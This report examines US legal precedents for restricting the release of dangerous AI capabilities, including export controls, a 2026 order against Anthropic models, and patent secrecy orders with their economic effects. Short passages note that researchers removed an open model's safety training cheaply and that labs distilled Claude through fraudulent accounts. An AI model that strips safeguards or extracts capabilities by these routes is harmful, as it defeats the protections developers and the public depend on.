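# Legal precedents for restricting the release of dangerous AI capabilities in the United States

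## What it means for a government to restrict a release

Several United States laws allow the federal government to delay, limit or stop the spread of a technology it considers dangerous. One lets officials withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Others govern nuclear information, the export of goods and know-how, industrial production in an emergency, and the government's own purchases. Congress wrote none of these laws for artificial intelligence (AI), but officials have begun to apply the export laws to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to switch off two such models for all users worldwide.

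How much an order restricting a release can achieve depends partly on the law behind it and partly on who already has a copy of the model.

### How a model reaches other people

The valuable part of a frontier model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can publish the weights, keep them private while letting people use the model, or choose something in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one that is fully open. For a government restricting a release, most of these distinctions matter less than whether anyone outside the company has the weights.

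With hosted access, the model runs on servers under the developer's control, and the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives a reply. The developer can monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. It loses each of these powers over any copy that someone else downloads (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). A legal order works through the same controls. The government can order one company to close the service instead of tracing millions of users. If officials change their minds, the company can reopen it. Public access to one of Anthropic's two models returned after 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. An order ends further use, but it cannot recall the answers that users have already received or the software they have written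 with them.

A developer can also limit access to selected partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of a model whose ability to find software flaws could help both attackers and defenders. In the company's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the first partners, which were to use the model for defensive work. It also mentions over 40 other organizations. By June the company was adding about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

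That month Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that pass sensitive requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 went to vetted organizations with some safeguards lifted. The trade publication VKTR called access control the key difference. A government can also base its restrictions on who gets access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 the department dropped its license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named entities. Partner access is about as reversible as public access, provided that partners use the model on the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

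In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, alter and pass on a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, concludes that the release cannot then be rolled back wholesale. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can therefore open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, an asymmetry that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats as a defining feature of the subject.

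A developer's safeguards also may not survive the release of a model's weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. But Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This limits the risk from amateurs but does little to limit the risk from foreign states, which are the usual concern of export law.

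A legal restriction on open-weight release therefore has to take effect before the weights are published. The time available between announcement and publication varies a good deal. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares the two dates for five models. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it. Developers published the weights of three later models on the day they announced them. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later.

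Theft leaves the government in much the same position as open release, except that the thief may keep the copy private. Criminal law can punish a thief who is identified and caught, but no order can restore control over the copy. The law is most useful before a theft, for example by requiring better security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known cases of confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also cited research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the weights are hard to steal.

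Competitors can partly copy a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories presumably gained some of the models' capability, and closing the accounts afterwards would not take it back. Withdrawing hosted access therefore cuts off use of the model itself but does less to undo what competitors have learned from it.

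### Why an order needs a statute

A federal agency can forbid something dangerous only if a statute, a law passed by Congress, gives it the authority to do so. A president can tell an agency how to use that authority, but an executive order does not ordinarily create authority that Congress has withheld. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system of government approval for AI models would require new legislation. It relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs, and that a customer of Anthropic has invoked it against the June order.

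The broadest survey of what existing law might do instead is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization. It examines whether the government could track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models without a new statute. It concludes that the government could not, but reviews eleven groups of authorities, from defense production to biological weapons law, that might each supply part of such a system. The memorandum was written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, and the later use of export law against Anthropic was much more aggressive than most of what LawAI considered likely. The basic difficulty is still that these authorities come from statutes with other purposes, each of which applies to a particular act.

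Patent secrecy applies when someone files a patent application. Export law applies when someone sends a controlled item abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. The Atomic Energy Act covers the disclosure of nuclear weapons information, and procurement rules cover companies that sell to the government. None of these laws restricts an act outside its scope, however dangerous the act may be. For example, the patent office cannot withhold a patent if a company keeps its invention as a trade secret and never applies for one. Similarly, the threat of losing government contracts does not affect a company that has no government customers.

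For AI models, the government's legal control is not clearest over the release routes it can most easily control in practice. Open-weight release is the hardest kind of legitimate release to reverse, yet LawAI explains that the export regulations generally do not apply to software that its maker has published without restrictions on further distribution. Hosted access is easy to shut off, but its status under the same regulations is in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the user of a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and calls it a stretch to treat a reply to a prompt as a release of the model's technology.

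### Four legal terms

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. In export law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of more than 3,000 kinds of item that need a license for some or all destinations. A license requirement is formally milder than a ban because the government may grant the license, but in practice it can have the same effect. The June order required a license only for foreign users. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

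The State Department licenses exports of arms, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software or technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the Commerce Department's primary authority in this field.

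Classification is an official decision that releasing certain information would harm national security. Only people with clearance and a need to know may see classified information. Classification normally covers information that the government produces or controls. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who produces it. Export lawyers also use "classification" to mean finding an item's place on the control list.

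A prior restraint is a government order or license requirement that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are suspicious of such restraints, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech.

### Four questions for comparing the instruments

A secrecy order on a patent and an export license for a computer program have little in common as legal documents, but they can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

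Legal instruments differ in whom they can bind. A US order can bind Anthropic but has no comparable power over Moonshot, a Chinese company, however strong the case for restricting its Kimi K3 model. This limit matters more when foreign developers offer close substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and Chinese developers have become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. Restricting one country's companies may therefore delay the spread of a capability by a matter of months, which helps only if someone uses that time well. Even within the United States, an instrument may bind only inventors, government contractors or exporters.

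Government restrictions differ in how quickly they take effect and who reviews them. A public rulemaking can take many months, while a company can publish model weights in an afternoon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a stated transaction. Just Security reports that the government does not make these letters public, so outsiders cannot easily check the reasons for them. By the time a judge hears the case, the company's business may already have been harmed.

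Restricted knowledge can escape through disclosure, copying or theft, and other people can also develop it independently. Leakage is hard to measure, and a restriction's success is especially hard to document because nobody can observe what a rival would have invented with better information. A restriction can still be worthwhile if some knowledge leaks. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, which has value even if everyone else catches up. The useful measure is therefore how long a restriction delays the people it is meant to stop, compared with how long the defenders need.

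Restricting a release can hinder invention and trade. An inventor under a secrecy order may be unable to sell the invention, and other researchers cannot build on it. Exporters lose customers, sometimes for good. Rasser argues that each unpredictable interruption of American models pushes businesses and governments toward cheaper Chinese ones. A restriction can also weaken the security it is meant to protect. Tse and colleagues write that open weights benefit defenders, who can inspect a model and run it on their own machines, and Axios reported that the June shutdown took a defensive tool away from American allies.

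### The main episodes

- 1940: With war approaching, Congress lets the patent office withhold patents and order inventors to keep their inventions secret.
- 1951: The Invention Secrecy Act makes that power permanent.
- 1954: A new Atomic Energy Act opens nuclear technology to private companies and keeps weapons information under federal control.
- 1979: The government obtains a court order that stops *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then drops the case after similar material appears elsewhere.
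- 1990s: Exporters of strong encryption software need a federal license. Daniel Bernstein, the author of an encryption program, challenges the requirement as a restraint on speech and wins in a district court.
- 2000: The Commerce Department relaxes most of its limits on the export of commercial encryption.
- 2018: The Export Control Reform Act puts the control of dual-use exports on a permanent statutory footing.
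- 2025: In January the Commerce Department issues a rule that controls exports of certain closed model weights and, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes, exempts published ones. In May it announces that it will rescind the rule.
- 2026: The Commerce Department issues its June order against Anthropic's two models. By October the administration has an unpublished framework for frontier models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system.

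## How a patent secrecy order works

To get a patent, an inventor must publish a description of the invention full enough for a skilled person to make it, and in return can stop others from using it for a limited time. A patent on a weapon therefore gives the public instructions for building one. To prevent this, Congress created temporary secrecy powers in both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made those powers permanent. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that without the Act, the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and opened the inventions to the public.

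Once someone applies for a patent, the Act gives the government unusual power over private ideas, even those it neither owns nor funded.

### From application to order

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application when it arrives. According to a union's court filing described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this work, spending little more than two minutes on each of about 600,000 applications a year. The union had a reason to make the screening look minor, because the White House had cited the Invention Secrecy Act when it removed patent staff from union representation on national security grounds, as IPWatchdog's *Trump Order Bars USPTO Patents Employees from POPA Membership* (2025) reported. Still, with so many applications, the first screening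 is unlikely to be thorough.

The screeners work from a classified list of sensitive technologies that the defense agencies supply. The most recent publicly available version dates from 1971, and Nestor found solar generators and inflatable boats on it alongside chemical warfare agents. An inventor today therefore has no reliable way to learn in advance which subjects can lead to a secrecy order.

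Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner of Patents first decides whether disclosing a private invention "might" be detrimental to national security. If so, the Commissioner lets the defense agencies, which include the Defense Department and the Department of Energy, inspect the application. If one of them concludes that disclosure "would" be detrimental, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The statute does not define "detrimental to the national security" or require the agency to weigh the danger against the value of publication.

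The test is looser when the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the research. The agency that holds the interest then decides alone, and it only has to find that disclosure might harm national security.

The patent office will not publish an application under security review until at least six months after filing or three months after referral to an agency, whichever is later, according to *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners. But until a secrecy order arrives, the applicant remains free under the Act to describe the invention in public, though export law may forbid sending the details abroad.

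### What the order forbids

A secrecy order covers the invention "in any form", according to the USPTO, not just the patent application. The applicant may not reveal the invention to anyone who did not already know of it, including the applicant's own employees. The order also covers any other application that contains a significant part of the same material. If the applicant has already told other people about the invention, the applicant must inform any of them who are Americans in the United States about the order and its penalties. If one of them was a foreigner, the applicant must not tell that person about the order and must report the disclosure to the USPTO.

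Examiners with security clearances go on assessing the application, but the office does not grant the patent while the order stands.

An order lasts one year. The Commissioner must renew it if the agency that requested it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. But orders in force during a war continue until a year after hostilities end, and those in force during a declared national emergency continue until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force for nearly three decades, so they did not need yearly renewal until 1979.

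The applicant can petition to have the order rescinded, for instance by showing that someone else has already published the same information. The USPTO forwards the petition to the defense agency for decision, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), so the agency that requested the order also decides whether to lift it. After a refusal, the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Act names no court that can lift an order. The USPTO expects only about five petitions for rescission a year, and another 20 for permission to disclose the invention or to modify the order.

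The Act also controls patent filings in other countries, since a foreign patent office would publish inventions the United States wants kept secret. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States must file there first and wait six months before filing abroad, unless the USPTO grants a license sooner. A US application automatically counts as a request for this license. An inventor who files abroad within those six months without a license loses the right to a US patent, unless the mistake was honest and the invention did not call for secrecy.

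A person who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner may also declare the invention abandoned, and the applicant then forfeits all claims against the government based on the invention. For a company with a valuable invention, this forfeiture may be a more serious threat than the criminal penalties.

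### Three types of order

Some orders leave a business almost untouched, while others stop nearly all discussion of the invention. The USPTO issues three types.

A Type 1 order applies to technical information that is unclassified but subject to export controls. The owner may still make and sell the product in the United States, sell it abroad with an export license, and seek patents in 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States. The USPTO's 1991 account, *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office*, explains that obeying a Type 1 order in practice means obeying the export rules. The main additional burden is that the USPTO does not issue a US patent.

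Type 2 orders cover classified information, or information that would qualify for classification, when the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must handle the invention like any other classified material, and may discuss it with people who hold the right clearance.

Type 3 is the general order, used when the other two types do not fit. It typically covers an invention that is sensitive enough to classify but whose owner has no security agreement. Because the owner has no approved system for sharing secrets, the order forbids any further disclosure without the Commissioner's permission. The office often relaxes this restriction with a document called Permit A. The permit allows the applicant to speak to federal officials and to the smallest necessary number of people "of known loyalty and discretion" who are working on the invention for the government (copy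 enclosed in Bremer, 1978, *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*). This helps inventors who want to sell to the Pentagon, but not those who want to sell to the public.

The strictest type of secrecy order tends to fall on the people with the fewest ties to the government. Most orders concern inventions that federal agencies made or paid for, and a defense contractor usually knows that its work is sensitive and already has a customer for it. Orders on private inventions in which the government has no property interest are called John Doe orders, and their recipients may have had no warning.

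### How many orders are in force

About 2,400 secrecy orders were in effect in 1951. The total had reached 5,540 by fiscal 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), a research group that obtains the figures from the USPTO. The total then fell but has since risen to 6,471. The table combines the group's fiscal 2017 report with its later compilation, *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

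| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The number of orders in effect grows because old orders rarely end. From 2020 to 2024 the patent office issued 674 orders and rescinded 81. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2017 that officials renew most orders year after year. Some inventions stay secret even after they have no plausible use. For example, an application filed in 1936 for a device to encode messages by hand did not become a patent until 2000.

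New orders nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, to 356. The Navy asked for 168 of them, up from 55, and the Air Force for 113, up from 43. The Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon office that reviews transfers of technology, went from 2 to 46. The Army accounted for 12, and inventions of foreign origin for 9. NASA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA together accounted for 5, the National Security Agency (NSA) for 2 and the Department of Energy for 1. Of the new orders, 145 were Type 1, 103 were Type 2 and 102 were Type 3, with 6 more from agencies outside the Defense Department. Orders on classified material rose most sharply, but the statistics don't show why. Even in 2024, the patent office issued an order on only about one application in 1,700.

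The count of zero John Doe orders for 2024 is hard to reconcile with the 102 general orders. According to the USPTO's 1991 account, the general order is meant for inventions in which the government has no known property interest, which is also what defines a John Doe order. Either the agencies now use the general order more widely or someone counted differently that year, so the zero does not show that the government has stopped silencing private inventors.

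The Federation's published table ends with 2024, so the figures for fiscal 2025 come from less official sources. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, reports 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new John Doe orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (bikepaths, 2024), an anonymous web page evidently updated since its stated date, gives the same total, with 102 orders added and 30 removed. Those changes exactly account for the increase from the official 2024 total.

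### The Davida and Nicolai orders

Two secrecy orders from the spring of 1978 show what happens when inventors resist. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a cryptographic device. Carl Nicolai and two fellow engineers in Seattle had applied to patent an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to sell. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted both inventions kept secret.

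Davida faced the usual penalties of a fine and prison if he violated the order. The Patent Office did not explain the order, say how long it would last or mention any way to appeal, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

The NSA was divided over the scrambler. According to a declassified agency history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021), neither the NSA's research directorate nor the one responsible for securing American communications thought Nicolai's invention should be classified. One senior official pointed out that the device relied on well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The director, Bobby Ray Inman, nevertheless chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested the order. The Act allowed this because it requires only an agency's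 opinion that disclosure would be harmful, and Inman's opinion was sufficient even though his specialists disagreed.

Both cases then reached the press, and protests followed. The Patent Office rescinded Davida's order in June 1978 and lifted the restriction on the scrambler in October.

A July 1978 letter from Bremer, patent counsel to the University of Wisconsin's research foundation, suggests that the appeal procedure played no part in getting Davida's secrecy order lifted. The letter encloses a secrecy order and its rescission with the names blanked out, but the case is evidently Davida's. Bremer explains that the foundation did not use the formal remedies. He says the order was lifted because of other steps taken by the administration of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, though he does not describe them in detail. After these steps, the agencies that had asked for the order reconsidered.

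Davida and Nicolai could campaign against their orders because the standard order forbids disclosing the invention and its details but doesn't forbid complaining about the order. This gives inventors some protection against misuse, but the protection is uneven. Davida, a professor backed by his university, had his order lifted within weeks. Nicolai and his fellow engineers, who had a product to sell, waited until the autumn, and an inventor who attracts no press coverage might wait much longer. Because the government withdrew both orders, no court had to decide whether they were lawful.

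### Claims for compensation

If a secrecy order delays a patent, the inventor can claim compensation under the Act once the patent office tells them that the patent would be ready to issue without the order. An inventor whose application fails on ordinary patent grounds therefore gets nothing under the Act, however long the order lasted.

An inventor seeking compensation must first apply to the agency that requested the secrecy order. The claim can cover damage from the secrecy and any government use of the invention. If the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just compensation, and the inventor may sue for the rest. For example, if the agency values the harm at $1 million and the inventor values it at $3 million, the agency can pay at most $750,000, and the inventor must sue for the other $2.25 million. The U.S. Code also lets an inventor who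 has not applied for compensation wait until the patent issues and then sue. The Code excludes people who made the invention while working full-time for the government.

In the early cases, government lawyers tried to keep inventors' suits for compensation out of court, but judges mostly let them proceed. In *Robinson v. United States* (1956), the appeals court held that an inventor could sue even though the Navy had rejected his claim outright, which left no partial award for a court to increase.

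Otto Halpern applied in March 1945 for a patent on an invention with military uses and soon received a secrecy order. In July 1951 he learned that the patent office would have allowed his claims. According to *Halpern v. United States* (Edelstein, 1957), the order was eleven years old and still in force when he sued, and the government asked the trial court to dismiss the case or suspend it indefinitely. If the government had won, it could have avoided paying for secrecy by prolonging it. In *Otto Halpern v. United States* (1958), the Second Circuit complained that the Act sets out its remedy with "a majestic simplicity" that ignores the problems of putting it into practice. The court let the suit proceed while the order was in force and accepted that a trial could be closed to the public.

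An inventor who has the right to sue for compensation may still not receive any. A company that had designed a gun sight for the Air Force, and had revealed its engineering information to a second manufacturer at the government's request, sued in 1955 and eventually won a judgment of more than $650,000. *Patents-Procedure-Applicability of Invention Secrecy Act Where Government Use of Invention is Authorized*, a law review note on the case, describes the litigation as protracted. The facts favored the company, because the Air Force had bought the sights and there were sales to count. Most people under a secrecy order have to prove what they would have earned from a product they were never allowed to market. Hansen points out that courts will not award speculative damages, and that the order itself can keep evidence of damages from ever existing. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the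 right to compensation was "more illusory than real", a judgment that Nestor repeats with approval.

### Why the speech question remains open

A John Doe order stops a private person from describing an idea that did not come from a government source. This looks very much like a prior restraint, and the Federation of American Scientists suggested in 2013 that such orders might be especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, though it knew of no such challenge. Nestor wrote in 2026 that secrecy orders still rarely reach court and that constitutional objections to them are even rarer. No court appears to have decided whether a John Doe order violates the freedom of speech.

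Part of the reason is that there are few possible plaintiffs, with an average of about 15 new ones a year from 2020 to 2024. The Act also provides only for a suit for compensation, so an inventor who wants to speak has to find another way to sue. Even then, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege. If the inventor persuades the agency to rescind the order, the case may end without a ruling because there may no longer be a live dispute for a judge to resolve. Nestor proposes that Congress let inventors keep their right to sue after a rescission, and argues that making it so hard to get a hearing may violate due process.

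Officials have used the power for more than 70 years without having to defend it on these grounds, mainly because they use it sparingly against private inventors and have backed down when a case became embarrassing. The lack of rulings therefore does not show that courts approve of the power.

### Two laboratories with the same method

In a hypothetical case, two American AI laboratories independently discover a training method that makes models much better at finding software flaws. Neither laboratory has government funding. Laboratory A applies for a patent, and Laboratory B keeps the method as a trade secret.

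A USPTO screener refers the application to the defense agencies, and the NSA concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security. If Laboratory A has no security agreement with the Defense Department, it will probably receive a general order. The laboratory then needs permission to publish a paper on the method, explain it to a new engineer or license it to another company. The order doesn't ban use of the method, so staff who already know it can go on training models with it.

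The order would also come late by the industry's standards. Months may pass between filing and order, and during that time Laboratory A could lawfully present the method at an American conference. It could even have published the method before filing, because patent law gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosures. Nestor argues that the patent reform that took effect in 2013 widened the exceptions for earlier disclosures, particularly those made abroad, making secrecy orders less effective. AI researchers commonly post their results online as soon as they have them, so there may be little left to keep secret by the time an order is issued.

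Laboratory B has not filed a patent application, so the office has nothing to screen, and the NSA could not use this law even if it considered the method extremely dangerous. Laboratory B may hire, publish and license as it likes, subject to export controls and any contracts it has signed. Not filing is also the more likely choice. *Protecting AI Innovation* (Mitchell, Bashor and Ehlers, 2025) reports that many companies are coming to prefer trade secrets for AI, partly because AI patents can be difficult or impossible to obtain. The risk of a secrecy order adds a small further reason not to file.

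Neither laboratory's model weights come under the Act merely because they are powerful. A patent application for a training method describes a procedure, and the weights are a product of that procedure. Publishing the weights would break Laboratory A's order only if it also revealed the method or material information about it, which weights ordinarily do not reveal. Customers who send prompts to a hosted model learn even less about how it was trained, so selling hosted access is even less likely to break the order. Laboratory A could therefore be under a strict secrecy order and still sell the dangerous capability to the public.

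Laboratory B could also defeat the order's purpose by publishing the method. The order is addressed to Laboratory A and those connected with its application, and the criminal penalty applies only to people who know that an order exists. If Laboratory B publishes without knowing of the order, Laboratory A can petition for rescission on the ground that the method is already public, but it must keep silent about the method until the agency agrees.

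## What patent secrecy did to leakage and invention

Economists can rarely measure how well secrecy orders prevent leakage or how much they hold back later invention, because the inventions are hidden from them too. World War II is an exception because the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war and ended most of them on a single day in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the records to trace what happened to the inventions and their owners.

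### The wartime program

Congress revived the secrecy power on July 1, 1940, soon after the fall of France. At first, an inventor who broke a secrecy order risked losing only the patent. A year later, Congress barred inventors from filing abroad without permission and added the fine and prison term that the 1951 Act kept.

Patent examiners sent any application that touched on national defense to a special division, where staff from four agencies read it, including the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's main program of wartime research contracts. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose a secrecy order, but lifting an order early required all four agencies to agree and took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave orders in effect. Inventors could not appeal an order.

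About one patent application in 25 received a secrecy order, compared with one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The share was much higher in some fields. Among applications that eventually became patents, officials had made 71 percent of those in cryptography secret in the peak year, 61 percent of those in radar and 62 percent of those in synthetic resins and rubber. Many of these inventions also had civilian uses. The orders could also cause companies to lose patent rights abroad. National Cash Register stood to lose its rights in Britain unless it pursued an application that its American order prohibited.

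On August 30, 1945, the Commissioner of Patents issued a general order ending wartime secrecy orders from November 30, except where an agency asked to keep them. Fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions. Officials who met that August to plan the change worried that a peacetime program would drive invention underground and slow technical progress.

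Gross identified 8,475 secret applications, about three quarters of the total, in the files of three wartime agencies. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979, and the rest were abandoned or still secret. The files also listed roughly 19,000 applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret, which provide a comparison group. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret long after the war. The measured effects are probably too small, because some patents from the unidentified quarter of secret applications are counted as open.

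### Companies that left their fields

For each company with at least one secrecy order, Gross calculated what share of its wartime applications in a given field officials had made secret. He then checked whether the company patented in that field in each five-year period before and after the war.

Companies with a larger share of their applications under secrecy orders were less likely to patent in the field after the war. Among owners without OSRD contracts, an increase in that share from zero to 100 percent was associated with a fall of about 40 percentage points in the chance of patenting in the field in 1946–50. The fall was still about 25 points in 1956–60, more than a decade after the orders ended. For owners with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the falls were 67 and 40 points. By this estimate, a small company with half its applications under secrecy was about 27 points less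 likely to patent in the field in 1946–50 than one with a tenth. OSRD contractors showed no clear effect, presumably because they had a customer who was allowed to know the secret.

Some of the affected owners stopped patenting in any field. The estimated fall was largest among those that had worked in only one field before the war. This result is less convincing because, when Gross grouped these owners by how much secrecy they later faced, the heavily affected ones were already falling behind in 1935–39, before any secrecy orders existed.

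Another weakness is that the measure of secrecy can be high simply because a company filed few applications. A company whose only wartime application was made secret has a share of 100 percent, while a company with one order among 20 applications has a share of 5 percent. The first company may have been giving up research anyway. This probably doesn't explain all of the results, because the contrast between contractors and outsiders is consistent, but the exact effect sizes call for some caution.

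Patent records also cannot show whether these companies invented less or merely patented less. Gross leans toward the first explanation. He argues that if the companies had simply switched to trade secrets, the large ones should have reacted most, but the small ones did. In 2012, when the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to economically important inventions, business and legal groups warned that doing so would discourage research or drive it away from the patent system.

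Secrecy may have kept products off the market too. Du Pont was then the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company with the most secrecy orders. Gross searched five editions of its product catalog for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Of the 45 terms from secret patents, none appeared in the 1944 edition and one appeared in the 1946 edition, although each of those editions contained about a tenth of the other terms. By the 1955–56 edition, the catalog included about the same share of both groups.

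If the secret terms had appeared at the ordinary rate, each of the two editions would have included only four or five of them, so the finding depends on a handful of missing products. Most of the terms also came from other companies' patents. Du Pont may have been unable to license those inventions, or may have sold a substitute under another name.

### Fewer inventions that built on the secret ones

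Researchers usually measure follow-on invention by counting the later patents that cite an earlier one. In the 1940s, patent examiners chose most of the citations, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related to an earlier one, but not that its inventor had read the earlier patent.

Secret patents eventually received about two and a half more citations than typical patents of the same field and year, which averaged fewer than five. This doesn't mean that secrecy encouraged anyone to build on them, because the reviewers had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret.

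The mass lifting of secrecy orders in 1945 helps separate the effect of secrecy from the reviewers' preference for important inventions. An invention filed in 1940 could spend five years under secrecy, while one filed in the spring of 1945 spent only months. Gross compared the secret patents from each year with open patents of the same technical class and filing year, then looked at how the difference changed over the war. If the reviewers' standards stayed the same, their preference affects early and late patents equally and drops out of the comparison. The share of reviewed applications that received orders rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, so if anything the reviewers became less selective, which would hide part of the harm from long secrecy.

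The table shows the results. The delays cover all secret patents, and the citation figures cover only those whose owners had no OSRD contract.

| Filing year | Extra wait for the patent because of secrecy (years) | Chance of any later citation, relative to 1940 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | baseline |
| 1941 | 2.3 | +2.6 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | +4.8 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +8.6 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +6.9 |
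| 1945 | 0.2 | +12.9 |

Secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than comparable patents that reviewers had let through, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. More citations would be expected for the secret patents because they covered more important inventions, but long secrecy appears to have erased that advantage. The trend is fairly steady, although only the 1943 and 1945 figures differ from the 1940 baseline at the usual 5 percent significance level.

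*WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the 1945 patents as nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited. This is a relative increase, equal to 12.9 percentage points, because about 86 percent of the patents in the sample received at least one citation.

Gross writes that, among the same owners without OSRD contracts, the 1945 secret patents also received roughly 1.65 times as many citations in total as the 1940 ones, after allowing for general differences between the years. His detailed table gives 1.77. The calculation does not compare patents within the same technical class, so it is less reliable than the result on the chance of any citation. Long secrecy made a patent less likely to receive one or two citations, but had no detectable effect on its chance of receiving four or more.

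Gross again found no detectable effect among OSRD contractors. They could ask permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers, and NBER notes that officials sometimes granted it. Contractors held 60 to 80 percent of the secret patents, so the measured loss of follow-on invention comes from the minority whose owners were outside the program. For all secret patents together, Gross found no significant difference between early and late filings.

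A temporary secrecy order could reduce citations over several decades because later inventors forgot the secret inventions for good, or only because the inventions missed the follow-on work they would have inspired in their first few years. Gross tested this by looking at how long after the original filing the citing patents were filed. Patents with short secrecy were much more likely than those with long secrecy to be cited by inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Three or four years after filing, an invention from 1940 was still secret, whereas one from 1945 had been open for most of that time. Gross describes the loss as a missing generation of follow-on work. Inventors apparently found and used the secret inventions once they were released.

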